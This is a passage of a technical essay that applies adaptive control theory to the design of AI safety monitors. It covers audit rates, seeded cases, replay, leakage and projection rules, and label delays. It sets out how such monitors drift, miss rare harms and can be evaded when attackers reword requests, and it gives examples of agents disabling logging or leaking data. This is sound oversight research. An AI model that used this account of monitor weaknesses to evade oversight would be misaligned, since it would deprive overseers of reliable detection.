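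### An example with audits

Suppose a monitor scores every case for suspiciousness and flags those that score above a threshold t. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for benign cases and 2 for harmful ones. One case in a hundred is harmful. Reviewers check all flagged cases and a random share q of the unflagged ones. Each false alarm raises the threshold by one small step. Each missed harmful case that an audit finds lowers it by ten steps, because a miss is worse than a false alarm.

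The threshold settles where the two pushes balance:

0.99 · [1 − Φ(t)] = 10 · 0.01 · q · Φ(t − 2)

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The left side is the rate of false alarms, and the right side is ten times the rate at which audits find missed harms.

| Unflagged cases audited | Threshold | Harmful cases missed | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Catch rate according to the labels |
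|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.75 | 40% | 400 | 60% |
| 10% | 2.46 | 68% | 68 | 83% |
| 1% | 3.13 | 87% | 9 | 94% |
| None | Rises without end | Approaches 100% | Approaches 0 | 100% |

The last column is the share of known harmful cases that the monitor flagged. With 1 percent audits, the monitor catches 13 of every 100 harmful cases and audits find about 0.9 more, so an operator who relies on the labels will conclude that the monitor catches 94 percent. With fewer audits, the monitor appears better and false alarms fall.

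A quiet period has the same effect as a low audit rate. If reviewers audit everything but only one case in a thousand is harmful, the threshold settles at 2.47 and the monitor misses 68 percent of harmful cases. A high threshold is partly reasonable here, since most flags are false alarms when harm is that rare. However, when harmful cases return to one in a hundred, the monitor starts out missing 68 percent of them, and each audited miss helps lower the threshold. With steps of 0.001, the threshold takes about 15,000 cases to fall below 1.9. As in Anderson's example, the failures provide the data that end the episode, but here they include real harm.

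An operator can correct for a low audit rate by giving more weight to each miss that reviewers find. If reviewers audit one unflagged case in ten, each miss they find stands for ten, so it should lower the threshold by 100 steps instead of 10. With this weighting, the threshold again settles around 1.75 at any audit rate above zero.

Auditing fewer cases makes the threshold noisier. At a 1 percent audit rate, reviewers find a miss only once in about 25,000 cases, and the threshold then drops by 1,000 steps at once. Compared with full auditing, the standard deviation of the threshold's random movement per case is about three times as large at a 10 percent rate and almost ten times as large at 1 percent. To keep the threshold as steady as with full auditing, the operator would have to make all steps about 9 times smaller at 10 percent and 90 times smaller at 1 percent, and the monitor would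 adapt that much more slowly. Noise in a parameter can also be dangerous in itself. Åström shows that random variation in a single coefficient is enough to make a simple, stable system burst occasionally.

### Random audits

In 1960, the Soviet engineer Feldbaum pointed out that a controller of an uncertain system has to disturb the system to learn about it, but that controlling it safely requires not disturbing it. Annaswamy and Fradkov summarise these two requirements as probing and caution. For a monitor, audits of passed actions are attractive because they separate learning from control. They provide labels without changing any decision, and take only reviewers' time.

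Finding missed harms takes many random audits, though, because such harms are rare. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits to check whether staff still understand the research that AI produces for them, and the same arithmetic applies here. If a quarter of cases would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.75¹⁷). In the monitor example with a threshold of 1.75, only about 0.4 percent of unflagged cases are harmful, so a 99 percent chance of finding one takes about 1,100 audits.

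Reviewers can improve on uniform auditing by auditing suspicious cases more often, as long as every case has a known chance of selection and the update weights each miss by the inverse of that chance. Suppose they audit 30 percent of the cases with scores between 1 and 1.75, and 5 percent of those below 1. Per 10,000 cases, they would do about 780 audits and find 8 misses. Auditing 10 percent of both groups would take about 950 audits and find 4 misses, and the updates would be about equally noisy. Reviewers still need to audit some cases below 1 because these include the harms that the monitor scores lowest. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* also recommends selecting some audits at random, to allow meaningful tracking of trends.

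The results of one round of audits can help an operator choose which records to audit next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) tests a tool for this on labels that a Qwen language model assigned to LinkedIn records. After 350 audits, the tool attributed 91 percent of the bias in the results to misses and recommended auditing unflagged records next. Such estimates are rough. In a synthetic test where misses caused 12 percent of the bias, the estimate after 400 audits was 45 percent, with an interval from 12 to 80 percent. The tool therefore split the next round between flagged and unflagged records. With 1,500 audits, the estimate fell to 21 percent, and the tool correctly chose flagged records. An operator with only a few hundred audits should therefore keep checking both groups.

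### Seeded test cases

Audits cannot find harmful cases that do not occur, so during a quiet period the operator can add harmful cases with known labels to the stream that the monitor scores. These seeded cases can be finished transcripts, so no agent has to carry out a harmful action. They resemble the small test signals that Åström suggested for controllers.

Someone still has to write the cases and make sure the labels are right. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) uses fictional, model-generated transcripts to test whether monitors catch misbehaving agents. Raters checked blinded copies of the transcripts to see whether each label pointed to the right message. That requires decisions about where harm begins. Under the instructions, drafting alone counts as harmless, and an agent's announcement of an action counts as a point where a monitor can still stop it. A monitor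 that trains on seeded cases will also learn such decisions.

The main objection is that artificial cases differ from real ones. The same physics governs an aircraft's response to a test signal and to a pilot's command, but a monitor may recognise an invented transcript by its style or its overly obvious harm. To see roughly how much this matters, suppose that the audit example has no audits and the operator instead adds one seeded case for every real harmful case, again lowering the threshold by ten steps for each seeded case the monitor misses.

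| Mean score of seeded cases | Threshold | Seeded cases caught | Real harmful cases caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (like real cases) | 1.75 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 2.09 | 82% | 46% |
| 4 | 2.48 | 94% | 31% |

Even the easiest seeded cases train the monitor better than unweighted 1 percent audits, with which it caught 13 percent. The objection therefore doesn't rule out seeded cases, but it is a strong reason not to trust the monitor's score on them. It is also more serious than it appears from these figures, because a real monitor has many parameters. Seeded cases about stolen passwords may teach it nothing about sabotaged code, however realistic they are.

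Random audits and seeded cases work best together. Audits find a few real misses, and if the monitor scores these lower than the seeded cases, the seeded cases are too easy. The operator can also write variations on the real misses as new seeded cases, which gives the monitor more examples of a failure that audits found only once or twice.

### Replaying old cases

A third way to keep the data informative is replay, which stores labelled cases and mixes them into every later update. Sangfor's guard does this when it retrains on all the data kept so far. Replay needs little new review and uses real cases. Control theory also supports it. Persistent excitation requires informative data in every window, but *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists several methods that need only one sufficiently informative interval. One of them, concurrent learning, stores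 data from that interval and uses them alongside current measurements.

If the agent or its attackers have changed, replaying old cases pulls the monitor toward settings that used to be right. Control engineers often discount old data for this reason, but discounting can again leave the estimator with too little informative data. Hovd and Bitmead multiply the weight of past data by 0.998 at every step, so after a quiet period of 2,000 steps, the last informative data have less than 2 percent of their original weight. Without any discounting, however, the estimator gradually stops learning and cannot follow even slow changes.

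For a monitor, a reasonable compromise is to discount ordinary cases quickly and rare harmful ones slowly, and to have reviewers recheck the stored labels after a major change to the agent. Replayed or seeded cases that have been used for training can no longer serve as an independent test before release.

### Learning only what the data determine

These remedies may still leave some parameters undetermined. If a monitor trains only a final scoring layer with 768 weights, it needs at least 768 labelled cases in each window to determine them all, because each case constrains only one combination of weights. It needs more if many cases are alike. Some recent methods are therefore designed to update only the combinations that the data can determine.

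Cao and colleagues define partial persistent excitation by replacing the identity matrix in the usual condition with a matrix that covers only some directions. In their example, the regressor is (sin t, −sin t), so the output depends only on the difference between the two parameters, and their sum can't be learned from any amount of data. Their algorithm identifies the informative directions from the incoming data. Without noise, its error in those directions shrinks exponentially.

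Hovd and Bitmead earlier used a similar idea against drift. They add up φφᵀ over a window of past data, find the directions in which the sum is large, and let the data update the parameters only in those directions. In the other directions, a weak pull holds the parameters near reference values. This stopped the drift in both of their simulations. Ordinary leakage pulls in every direction, and Cao and colleagues note that systems can burst with or without it. Applied to a monitor's final layer, the method would keep the monitor's treatment of an attack from drifting during a month in which that attack did not occur. It would not improve that treatment either, and it would not correct reference values that were wrong.

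Several learners can also make up for gaps in each other's data. Cao and colleagues prove that a network of estimators, none of which has enough data alone, can learn all the parameters by exchanging estimates with their neighbours, provided that each direction in parameter space is informative for at least one of them. For example, one company's monitor might see many attempts to leak data, while another's might see many attempts to delete backups. The theorem assumes that all the estimators are learning the same parameters, which is more realistic for some kinds of harm than for others. Most companies would object to stolen passwords, but as LiSA's privacy cases illustrate, whether an agent may share a particular document depends on the workplace.

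## Limiting how far updates can move the monitor

Audits, seeded cases and replay make a monitor's training data more informative, but quiet periods and biased labels will remain. From about 1980, control engineers also changed the update law itself, so that poor data could do only limited damage. The unprotected law is dθ/dt = −γ · e · φ, where θ is a parameter, e the error and φ the signal that θ multiplies. These are the standard modifications:

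| Rule | Update (dθ/dt) | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | −γ[eφ + σ(θ − θ_ref)] | A reference value θ_ref |
| Switched leakage | The same, but σ = 0 while θ is inside a permitted set | A set that contains good parameters |
| Error-scaled leakage (e-modification) | −γ[eφ + σ‖e‖(θ − θ_ref)] | A reference value |
| Dead zone | −γeφ if ‖e‖ exceeds d₀, otherwise 0 | The largest error that disturbances alone can cause |
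| Projection | −γeφ, without any part that would leave a permitted set | A convex set that contains good parameters |
| Normalised step | −γeφ/(m + ‖φ‖²) | Nothing about the size of the signals |

Here ‖e‖ is the size of e, and σ and m are positive constants that the designer picks. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

In the scalar example of drift, the gain k follows dk/dt = x². Under a constant disturbance of d = 0.5, k climbed from 2 to 16.2, the value at which the two neglected lags make the loop unstable.

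### Leakage

Annaswamy and Fradkov describe an adaptive controller as a nonlinear integrator, which a disturbance can wind up without limit. Leakage makes the integrator forget. The reference value is usually zero, so with σ = 0.01 the update in the example becomes

dk/dt = x² − 0.01k

While k changes slowly, x stays close to 0.5/(k − 1). The gain therefore stops rising where 0.25/(k − 1)² = 0.01k, which gives k = 3.63, far from the limit of 16.2. The price is a lasting error of 0.19. Less leakage gives a smaller error but lets k come closer to the limit:

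| Leakage σ | k with d = 0.5 | Error with d = 0.5 | Error with no disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.09 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 3.63 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 6.98 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.0001 | 14.2 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.00001 | Passes 16.2, unstable | – | 0.003 |

For plants without unmodeled dynamics, leakage keeps every signal bounded under any bounded disturbance, and the designer doesn't need to know how large the disturbance is. The proof uses the Lyapunov function V from the autopilot example. If θ* stands for the two ideal gains and v_max for the largest disturbance, then

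dV/dt ≤ −½aₘe² − ½bσ‖θ − θ*‖² + ½v_max²/aₘ + ½bσ‖θ*‖²

Leakage adds the second term, which ensures that V falls whenever the error is large enough or the gains are far enough from their correct values. Without this term, the gains can drift while the error is small.

The resulting bound can be very loose. With Åström's numbers (aₘ = 2, b = 0.5, ideal gains of 4 and 2), γ = 1, σ = 0.01 and disturbances of up to 0.4, V falls whenever the gains are more than 6 away from the ideal ones. That guarantees only that the error eventually stays below about 4.2, whereas with the ideal gains the same disturbances could sustain an error of at most 0.2.

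### How leakage causes bursts

The last column of the table shows a stranger drawback of leakage. Even with no disturbance, it prevents the controller from bringing the error to zero, which the unprotected controller would do. Once x is close to zero, x² is negligible and k decays. When k falls below 1, the control is too weak to stabilize the plant and x grows again. The two effects balance only at k = 1, the edge of instability, where x² must equal 0.01 and the error is therefore 0.1.

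The loop approaches this point in bursts. Suppose the disturbance ends while k is 3.63. Over the 129 seconds k takes to fall to 1, the error almost disappears. If the error is 0.001 when k reaches 1, it needs about half a minute to grow large enough to stop k from decaying, and by then k is about 0.75. The error then shoots up to roughly 0.3, drives k well above 1 and dies away, and k starts to decay again. The smaller the error is when k reaches 1, the further k falls and the larger the next burst. In this example successive bursts shrink, but any disturbance that comes and goes starts a new series.

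Hsu and Costa (1987), in *Bursting phenomena in continuous-time adaptive systems with a σ-modification*, showed that leakage alone can cause bursts. Stepanyan and Krishnakumar rerun the example and explain the mechanism in *Input and Output Performance of M-MRAC in the Presence of Bounded Disturbances*. With no command and no disturbance, the system has a resting point at which all the adjustable gains are zero. Leakage pulls the gains toward zero, but the plant is unstable without control. In their simulation with σ = 0.03, the error burst repeatedly, and raising the adaptation gain from 1 to 100 made the bursts smaller but did not remove them. They note that designers run into this problem when they choose a small σ to keep the lasting error small and the input is not varied enough.

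Their remedy is to let the reference model move toward the plant whenever the two differ, which removed the bursts in simulation. A simpler remedy is to choose a better reference value for the leakage to pull the gain toward. If that value is 5 instead of 0 in the scalar example, so that dk/dt = x² − 0.01(k − 5), the gain k settles at 6 under the disturbance, with an error of 0.1. When the disturbance ends, k returns to 5, the error goes to zero and no burst follows. Designers of a new controller may not know such a value, but the operator of a monitor usually has a candidate, the last version that passed testing.

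Leakage also erases what a controller learned about conditions that are currently absent. In *The Issue of Transients in Leakage-based Model Reference Adaptive Control*, Tao, Roy and Baldi (2020) consider plants that switch between several modes, each with its own gains. While a mode is inactive, leakage makes its gains decay exponentially, so the controller must relearn them at every switch.

### Leakage outside a permitted set

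Switched leakage avoids most of these drawbacks by acting only when the parameters leave a permitted set. In the scalar example, if leakage starts at k = 10, the disturbance drives k to 10 in about 16 minutes and holds it there with an error of 0.056. When the disturbance ends, k stays at 10 and the error goes to zero.

Gibson and Acharya give a short proof for a learner that predicts y = θ* · x + d from known features x, with a disturbance d of limited size. The learner takes normalised steps and adds leakage outside the permitted set. Take this set to be all parameters with ‖θ‖ ≤ M, and suppose that it contains the true parameters θ*. Let V = ‖θ − θ*‖² be the squared distance from the truth. In one step, V changes by at most

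−(α/2) · [(θ − θ*) · x]²/(m + ‖x‖²) − ¼σ · θ · (θ − θ*) + c · d_max²

where α sets the step size, d_max is the largest disturbance and c is a constant. The first term is never positive. The last is the harm that the disturbance can do, and it has a fixed limit. Everything depends on the middle term.

Inside the set, σ is zero and the middle term vanishes, but the parameters are already bounded there. Outside it, ‖θ‖ is larger than M and therefore larger than ‖θ*‖, so θ · (θ − θ*) is positive and the pull reduces V. This reduction grows roughly with the square of ‖θ‖, while the increase caused by the disturbance doesn't grow. Beyond some distance, the reduction is larger than the increase, and V falls. The parameters can therefore leave the permitted set, but only by a limited amount.

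The proof assumes that the features are bounded. The designer of a control loop would have to prove this, but the assumption is easier to justify for a monitor because many neural networks rescale their internal signals to a fixed size. The proof doesn't give a rate at which mistakes disappear, and it allows the parameters to move anywhere inside the set.

### Scaling leakage by the error, or ignoring small errors

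The e-modification makes leakage proportional to the size of the error, so the leakage fades once the controller performs well. With dk/dt = x² − 0.01‖x‖k, the gain in the example settles at 7.6 under the disturbance, with an error of 0.076. After the disturbance ends, the error vanishes so quickly that k hardly changes.

Like ordinary leakage, this rule keeps the signals bounded without requiring the designer to know the size of the disturbance, but it doesn't fully remove the pull toward a bad reference value. If a disturbance of 0.0001 remains, k still drifts down toward 1, but over about 53 days instead of two minutes. The pull is also strongest when the error is large, which may be when the plant has changed and the controller needs to move away from its old settings.

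With a dead zone of 0.1, k changes only when the error exceeds 0.1. In less than three minutes, k stops at 6. Because it doesn't decay, it stays there whether or not the disturbance continues.

The rule depends on a good estimate of the disturbance. With a dead zone of 0.03, k would have to pass 17 before the error became small enough to stop the updates, and the loop would fail before then. With a dead zone of 0.1 but a disturbance of 2, k would rise toward 21. If the dead zone is too wide, the controller never corrects some errors that it could have removed.

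Early stopping, the machine-learning counterpart of a dead zone, permanently ends a training run once the error on held-out data starts to rise. A dead zone instead allows learning to resume when the error grows again.

### Projection and unmodeled dynamics

Projection uses the ordinary update inside a permitted set. At the boundary, it removes the part of the update that points outward and keeps the rest. Most designers use a smoother version that gradually weakens the outward part within a thin layer near the boundary. In the scalar example, a limit of k = 10 gives the same result as switched leakage, except that k can never exceed 10.

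If the set is convex and contains the ideal parameters, removing the outward part of an update never leaves the parameters further from the ideal than the full update would. The original Lyapunov proof therefore still works, and without a disturbance the error still goes to zero, which ordinary leakage doesn't guarantee. If the ideal parameters lie outside the set, the controller never reaches them. The designer also has to ensure that every point in the set is safe. In the example, a limit of k = 20 would keep the gain bounded but still allow the loop to fail at 16.2.

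That failure comes from unmodeled dynamics, against which guarantees are much harder to obtain than against bounded disturbances such as gusts, whose effect has a fixed limit. The effect of an unmodeled lag grows with the control signal, which is a product of gains and measurements. If the gains and measurements can both grow, no term in the Lyapunov calculation is certain to outweigh that effect.

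Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* (2011), use projection to remove one of the two factors. Projection bounds the gains without first requiring a bound on the error. The unmodeled effect can then grow only in proportion to the plant's state, and the system can be analyzed as a linear one whose coefficients vary within known limits. Earlier results held only for plants that started close enough to their targets, but Matsutani and colleagues prove that all signals stay bounded from any starting state of the plant. They argue that the other modifications could not have achieved this.

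Their condition on the unmodeled part can be written as

B · U · θ_max < s_m · s_u

B is the largest possible strength of the plant's response to control, U is how strongly the control signal excites the unmodeled part, and θ_max is the limit on the feedback gains. On the right, s_m and s_u are the slowest settling rates of the reference model and the unmodeled part. For example, if B = 1, U = 2, s_m = 2 and s_u = 20, θ_max must be below 20. If s_u is 4 instead, θ_max must be below 4. The theorem also requires the permitted set to contain the ideal gains, so if the ideal gain were 5 in this second case, no set would satisfy it.

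The theorem also requires that the controller measure the plant's entire state and that the designers know how the control enters the plant, including the sign of its effect. It guarantees only that the signals stay bounded, not that the error becomes small. Matsutani and colleagues extend it to pure time delays, but acknowledge that the condition is then quite restrictive and essentially requires a plant that is stable without control. The scalar plant is not stable without control, so this extension would not cover it even if its two lags were a single delay.

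The operator of a monitor can't check this inequality, because nobody can state how fast an agent's hidden memory settles. Its direction is still useful, because it shows that the monitor must adapt within a narrower range when the effects the operator has left out are slower.

### Normalising the step

A fixed step size can be far too large when inputs are large. Suppose a learner's prediction is off by 5 on a case whose only feature is 10. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the update changes the prediction by 0.1 × 5 × 10² = 50, which leaves an error nine times as large as the original. A normalised update uses a step size of α/(m + ‖x‖²) instead. With m = 1 and α = 1, it changes the prediction by about 4.95, which leaves an error of about 0.05.

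A normalised update changes the prediction for the same case by α‖x‖²/(m + ‖x‖²) times the error. If α is between 0 and 2, the change is less than twice the error, so the update can't make the prediction worse. Gibson and Acharya use this to prove that, without disturbances, the parameters never move further from the true ones and the prediction error goes to zero.

Normalising does almost nothing against slow drift. In the scalar example it changes the update to dk/dt = x²/(1 + x²). Because x is small throughout, the loop fails only about 14 seconds later than it would without normalising. Designers therefore combine it with one of the other rules, as Gibson and Acharya do in their proof for switched leakage.

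### The same rules in a monitor

Leakage corresponds to a penalty for departing from a trusted version of the monitor. For a network trained from a trusted version, the operator should penalise distance from the trusted weights. The most common form of regularisation, often called weight decay, pulls the weights toward zero, which is a meaningless reference for such a network. Weight decay does pull in the right direction when the monitor trains only a detachable set of added weights, because setting those weights to zero restores the original model. *SafeCoEvo* penalises differences in verdicts rather than in weights.

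The forgetting that Tao and colleagues describe will affect monitors too. If each update pulls the weights 1 percent of the way back to the trusted version, less than 1 percent of what the monitor learned about an attack remains after 500 updates without an example of it. Replaying the old cases prevents this, as would adding the lesson to the trusted version.

Projection is easiest to apply to a threshold. In the audit example, where reviewers checked only 1 percent of the unflagged cases, the threshold rose to 3.13 and the monitor missed 87 percent of harmful cases. If the operator had capped the threshold at 2, the monitor would have missed 50 percent, but it would have raised about 225 false alarms per 10,000 cases instead of 9. Capping the threshold doesn't put a limit on the miss rate, however. If attackers reword their requests so that the average score of harmful cases falls from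 2 to 1, the monitor misses 84 percent of them even with the cap.

With a dead zone, the operator leaves the monitor unchanged if it disagrees with reviewers no more often than they disagree with each other. If two careful reviewers disagree on 4 percent of cases, the operator has little reason to retrain a monitor that disagrees with them on 3 percent. A dead zone at least 5 percent wide would have stopped the drift in the earlier example, where reviewers cleared the mildest 5 percent of flags every week. But if 20 of 1,000 reviewed cases involve deleted backups and the monitor gets all 20 wrong, its total disagreement may be only 2 percent, and it never learns from them. The operator should therefore measure disagreement separately for each kind of harm, and have several reviewers judge the cases when a kind is too rare to give a reliable rate.

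Clipping partly normalises updates by shortening any that exceed a set length. Small changes can still add up, as in *SafeCoEvo*, so clipping needs to be combined with a penalty or a hard limit.

Some other training methods look like normalised steps but behave differently under drift. One is Adam, which is among the most widely used and which Gaudio and colleagues list as a counterpart of adaptive gains. Adam divides a running average of the slope by the square root of a running average of the squared slope. The quotient is 1 whether the slope stays at 0.001 or at 1, so a slight but constant bias in the labels can move a weight about as fast as a strong one.

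### What survives in a neural network

Some of the bounds still hold for any network because they depend only on arithmetic. An operator can keep the weights within a fixed distance of the trusted version by projecting them back after every update. Clipping and leakage can also limit drift when used together. If clipping limits the gradient used in each update to length G, and leakage pulls toward the trusted weights with strength σ, the weights can't drift further than G/σ from the trusted version, because at that distance the pull back is as strong as the largest possible push away.

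The guarantees about errors mostly don't hold for deep networks. They rely on updates that bring the parameters closer to the ideal ones, or at least no further away, and a gradient step in a deep network need not do that. According to Annaswamy and Fradkov, most stability proofs for controllers with neural networks let only the outer layer learn. Very few results cover networks whose hidden layers also learn. Annaswamy and Fradkov also describe a case similar to replacing a monitor's agent, in which engineers train a neural controller thoroughly for one plant and the plant then changes in a way nobody anticipated. Annaswamy and Fradkov consider such a system highly prone to bursting and call its analysis an open problem.

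When only the final layer is trained, limiting how far its weights can move also limits how far any score can move. The score is θ · f(x), where θ is the final layer's weights and f(x) is the vector that the frozen layers compute for case x. If f(x) always has Euclidean length 10 and projection keeps θ within 0.05 of its trusted value, no score can change by more than 0.5. If the alarm threshold is fixed, every action that the trusted version scored more than 0.5 above it stays flagged, however rare the action is. When a deep network's earlier layers are trained too, a similar calculation has to multiply together how much each layer could amplify a change, and the resulting bound is usually too large to be useful.

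Limiting the average divergence gives much weaker protection. Suppose that one action in 10,000 is an attempt to disable logging, and that an update lowers the probability of flagging such an attempt from the trusted guard's 95 percent to 5 percent. By the KL measure that SafeCoEvo uses, the divergence is 2.65 on each of these attempts but only 0.00026 averaged over all actions. Raising the chance of a flag on every other action from 2 to 3 percent would give an average of 0.0022, about eight times as much. A penalty on the average would therefore penalize a slightly stricter guard far more than one that misses most attempts in a whole category of harm.

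A limit of ε on the average divergence allows a divergence of up to ε/p within a category that makes up a share p of the traffic. If p is 1/10,000, even a strict limit of 0.001 allows a divergence of 10 within that category. The operator can instead limit the divergence within each category, using stored or seeded cases, but only for categories somebody has already thought of.

All these limits also preserve the trusted version's mistakes. Suppose the trusted version fails to flag agents that leak data in many small transfers, and reviewers now label such cases correctly. In a simple model with one parameter per kind of harm, the labels pull that parameter toward the right value with a strength equal to the share p of such cases, and the penalty pulls it back toward the trusted version's value with strength β. The parameter ends up p/(p + β) of the way to the right value. With β = 0.01, the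 monitor corrects 91 percent of a mistake that affects one case in ten, but only 9 percent of one that affects one case in a thousand. Giving the rare cases more weight helps while they are in the training data. After they leave it, the penalty gradually restores the old mistake, unless the operator has also corrected the trusted version.

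## Setting the pace of updates

Operators who limit how far updates can move a monitor still have to choose how fast it should move. A monitor that learns slowly stays wrong for longer, so operators have a reason to speed up learning. But in a feedback loop, a correction based on outdated evidence can do harm.

### Late labels

Suppose a monitor's threshold is off by x from its best value. The operator updates it once per batch of cases, and each update removes a fraction a of the error that the newest labels reveal. If reviewers take D batches to label a case, those labels describe the error as it was D batches ago:

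x(n + 1) = x(n) − a · x(n − D)

Without a delay, the error dies out for any a below 2, and a = 1 removes it in one update. With a delay of one batch, a = 1 no longer removes the error, because the operator keeps correcting a mistake that an earlier update has already fixed. If the error is 1 in two successive batches, the next errors are 0, −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, and the pattern repeats forever.

The error dies out only if a is positive and

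a < 2 sin(π/(4D + 2))

| Delay D (batches) | Stable if a is below | No overshoot if a is at most | Length of one full swing at the limit (batches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.082 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 42 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 122 |

Substituting x(n) = zⁿ into the update gives z^D · (1 − z) = a. The error dies out if every solution z, including the complex ones, lies inside the unit circle. This holds for very small a. At the limit, a solution reaches the circle, so z = e^(iω) and the error swings forever without growing or shrinking. The left side then has size 2 sin(ω/2), which must equal a. Its angle, (D + ½)ω − π/2, must be a multiple of 2π because a is positive, and zero gives the smallest a. So ω = π/(2D + 1), and putting this into a = 2 sin(ω/2) gives the formula. *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0* (Matsunaga,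 1999) proves that solutions only cross the circle outward as a grows, so a loop that has become unstable stays unstable at every larger a.

Matsunaga credits the result to Levin and May, who published it in a journal of population biology in 1976, and to Kuruklis. *Mixed-gradients Distributed Filtered Reference Least Mean Square Algorithm* later derived the same limit for noise cancelling with updates that arrive late over a network, and *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) derived it for neural networks whose training is spread over many processors. In a *PipeMare* simulation with a delay of 10 steps, the error diverged at a = 0.2. By the equation above, the error doubles about every 35 steps at these values.

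The timing of the swings explains why late labels do so much damage. At the limit, a full swing takes 4D + 2 batches, so the labels are about a quarter of a swing late. The threshold adds up past corrections, so it lags them by another quarter. Together these delays make half a swing, so the correction pushes the threshold the wrong way, as in the phase mechanism that Rohrs and colleagues described.

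For long delays, the limit is close to 1.57/D, so the updates that the operator makes while one batch waits for its labels may together remove at most about one and a half times the error. *IGT-OMD* (2026), a paper on learning from delayed feedback, uses a simpler and safer rule that amounts to a ≤ 1/(2D), or 0.05 for a delay of 10. According to the same analysis, a smaller step doesn't correct a constant bias in the error signal, because the learner settles at the same wrong value whatever the step size.

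The limit on correction speed still applies when updates are less frequent. If labels arrive a month late, a daily update can remove at most 5 percent of the error and a weekly update at most 35 percent, which is about the same rate per day.

### Avoiding stale corrections

An operator can avoid the limit by collecting labels on cases that the current version judged before making the next update. Each correction then addresses an error that still exists, and any a below 2 is stable. The monitor also stays unchanged between updates, which makes it easier to tell what each one did.

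Another way is to rescore old cases. The limit applies when an update uses the verdict that the monitor gave at the time, for example by raising the threshold one step for each false alarm. If the operator stores the case and scores it with the current monitor once the label arrives, the update uses the current monitor's error instead. The review delay then no longer matters for the monitor's own mistakes, but it still matters for the agent's behaviour, because an old transcript records how the agent acted under an old monitor.

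A monitor with many parameters has a different value of a for each kind of case, and the largest has to stay below the limit. Yang and colleagues checked this on a regression with 12 parameters, where the steepest direction of the error predicted when training would diverge. In a monitor, the steepest direction will usually belong to the most common cases. Suppose labels arrive 10 batches late and each update removes 10 percent of the error on ordinary file edits. The error on a kind of attack that is a hundred times rarer may then fall by only 0.1 percent per batch. To speed this up, giving the rare cases more weight is safer than raising the overall learning rate, which would make the verdicts on file edits swing.

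### Time-scale separation

Time-scale separation means making one part of a coupled system change much more slowly than another. The fast part then settles before the slow part has changed noticeably, so engineers can analyse the two separately. Ioannou and Kokotovic (1982), in *Singular Perturbations and Robust Redesign*, analysed how an adaptive controller behaves when the separation is imperfect.

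The simplest case resembles the scalar example of drift but has no disturbance. The plant's variable is y, the controller applies −Ky, and K follows dK/dt = γy², where γ is the adaptation gain. The part of the plant that the designer neglected settles in a time proportional to μ, so when μ is small, that part is fast compared with the rest.

Without the neglected part, y would go to zero from any starting point. When that part is included, Ioannou and Kokotovic prove this only for starting points inside a certain region, which grows to cover every starting point as μ approaches zero. For a given μ, a larger γ makes the region smaller, and the guarantee disappears once γ is of the order of 1/μ.

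In their simulations, K started at 3. With K held fixed, this plant is stable for K between 4 and 1/μ − 4.

| μ | Adaptation gain γ | Starting y | Stable range for a fixed K | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 4 to 16 | y goes to zero |
| 0.05 | 5 | 2.4 | 4 to 16 | Unstable |
| 0.07 | 5 | 1 | 4 to 10.3 | Unstable |
| 0.05 | 30 | 1 | 4 to 16 | Unstable |

K has to rise to reach the stable range, and under this rule it can never fall. A larger initial error or adaptation gain can push K past the upper end of the range, and that upper end is lower when the neglected part is slower.

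Leakage kept the error bounded in some runs where the plant had to follow a moving command. With a fast command and μ = 0.05, a leakage of 0.06 was too weak, but 0.08 was enough. With a slower command and μ = 0.08, the error grew without limit regardless of the leakage.

For a monitor, the neglected part is mostly the agent's reaction. Users change their requests after a tighter threshold, and the agent's memory fills with notes about refusals. These reactions may take weeks to settle, whereas the neglected parts in an aircraft settle within a fraction of a second. The monitor's updates therefore have to be slow even compared with these reactions.

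### Learning inside a control loop

Two papers from 2026 apply time-scale separation to newer kinds of learning system. In *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, Lippi (2026) studies a neural network that helps control a machine. Engineers train such a network on data collected while another controller runs the machine. Once the network takes part in control, the machine moves through different states, which the training data do not represent.

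Lippi proves that continued learning converges to a local optimum under two conditions. A conventional controller must make the machine settle whenever the network's weights are frozen, and the slope of the loss must change by at most a constant L times the change in the weights. The learning rate then has to stay below 2/L, which is the ordinary limit for gradient descent and the same as a < 2 in the case without delay. The machine's settling time doesn't appear in this limit because the proof evaluates each update as if the machine had already settled. The theorem therefore assumes that updates are slow compared with settling, and an engineer still has to find out how slow they must be.

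The test used a simulated oscillator that stands in for one joint of a wearable robot. A network with eight hidden units learned from small movements and then had to handle large ones. With its weights frozen, it diverged in 64 of 100 trials. The table gives the mean squared tracking error in the other 36.

| Controller | Tracking error |
|---|---|
| Conventional controller alone | 0.204 |
| With frozen network | 0.122 |
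| With network learning at a suitable rate | 0.004 |
| With network learning too slowly | 0.710 |
| With network learning too fast, gradients unlimited | 19.3 |

Learning too slowly was worse on average than not learning at all, although the variance of 14 suggests that a few very bad runs account for much of that average. A classical adaptive controller with linear parameters had an error of 0.006, almost as low as the best network.

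Eslami and Yu treat speed as one claim on a shared stability budget. Their system has a settling rate, at which errors shrink when nothing else changes. Adaptation, delay and switching between controllers each use up part of it. With the constants from their simulation, the condition is

0.609 > 0.8 × (adaptation rate) + 2.5 × (delay) + 0.79 / (time between switches)

In the stable run, the adaptation rate was 0.15, the delay was 0.03 seconds and the time between switches was 4 seconds, which makes the right side of the condition 0.39. If the delay rose to 0.1 seconds, the highest permitted adaptation rate would fall from 0.42 to 0.20. In the unstable run, the right side was 5.27. These values are too far apart to test how exact the condition is. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that exceeds its budget may still be stable.

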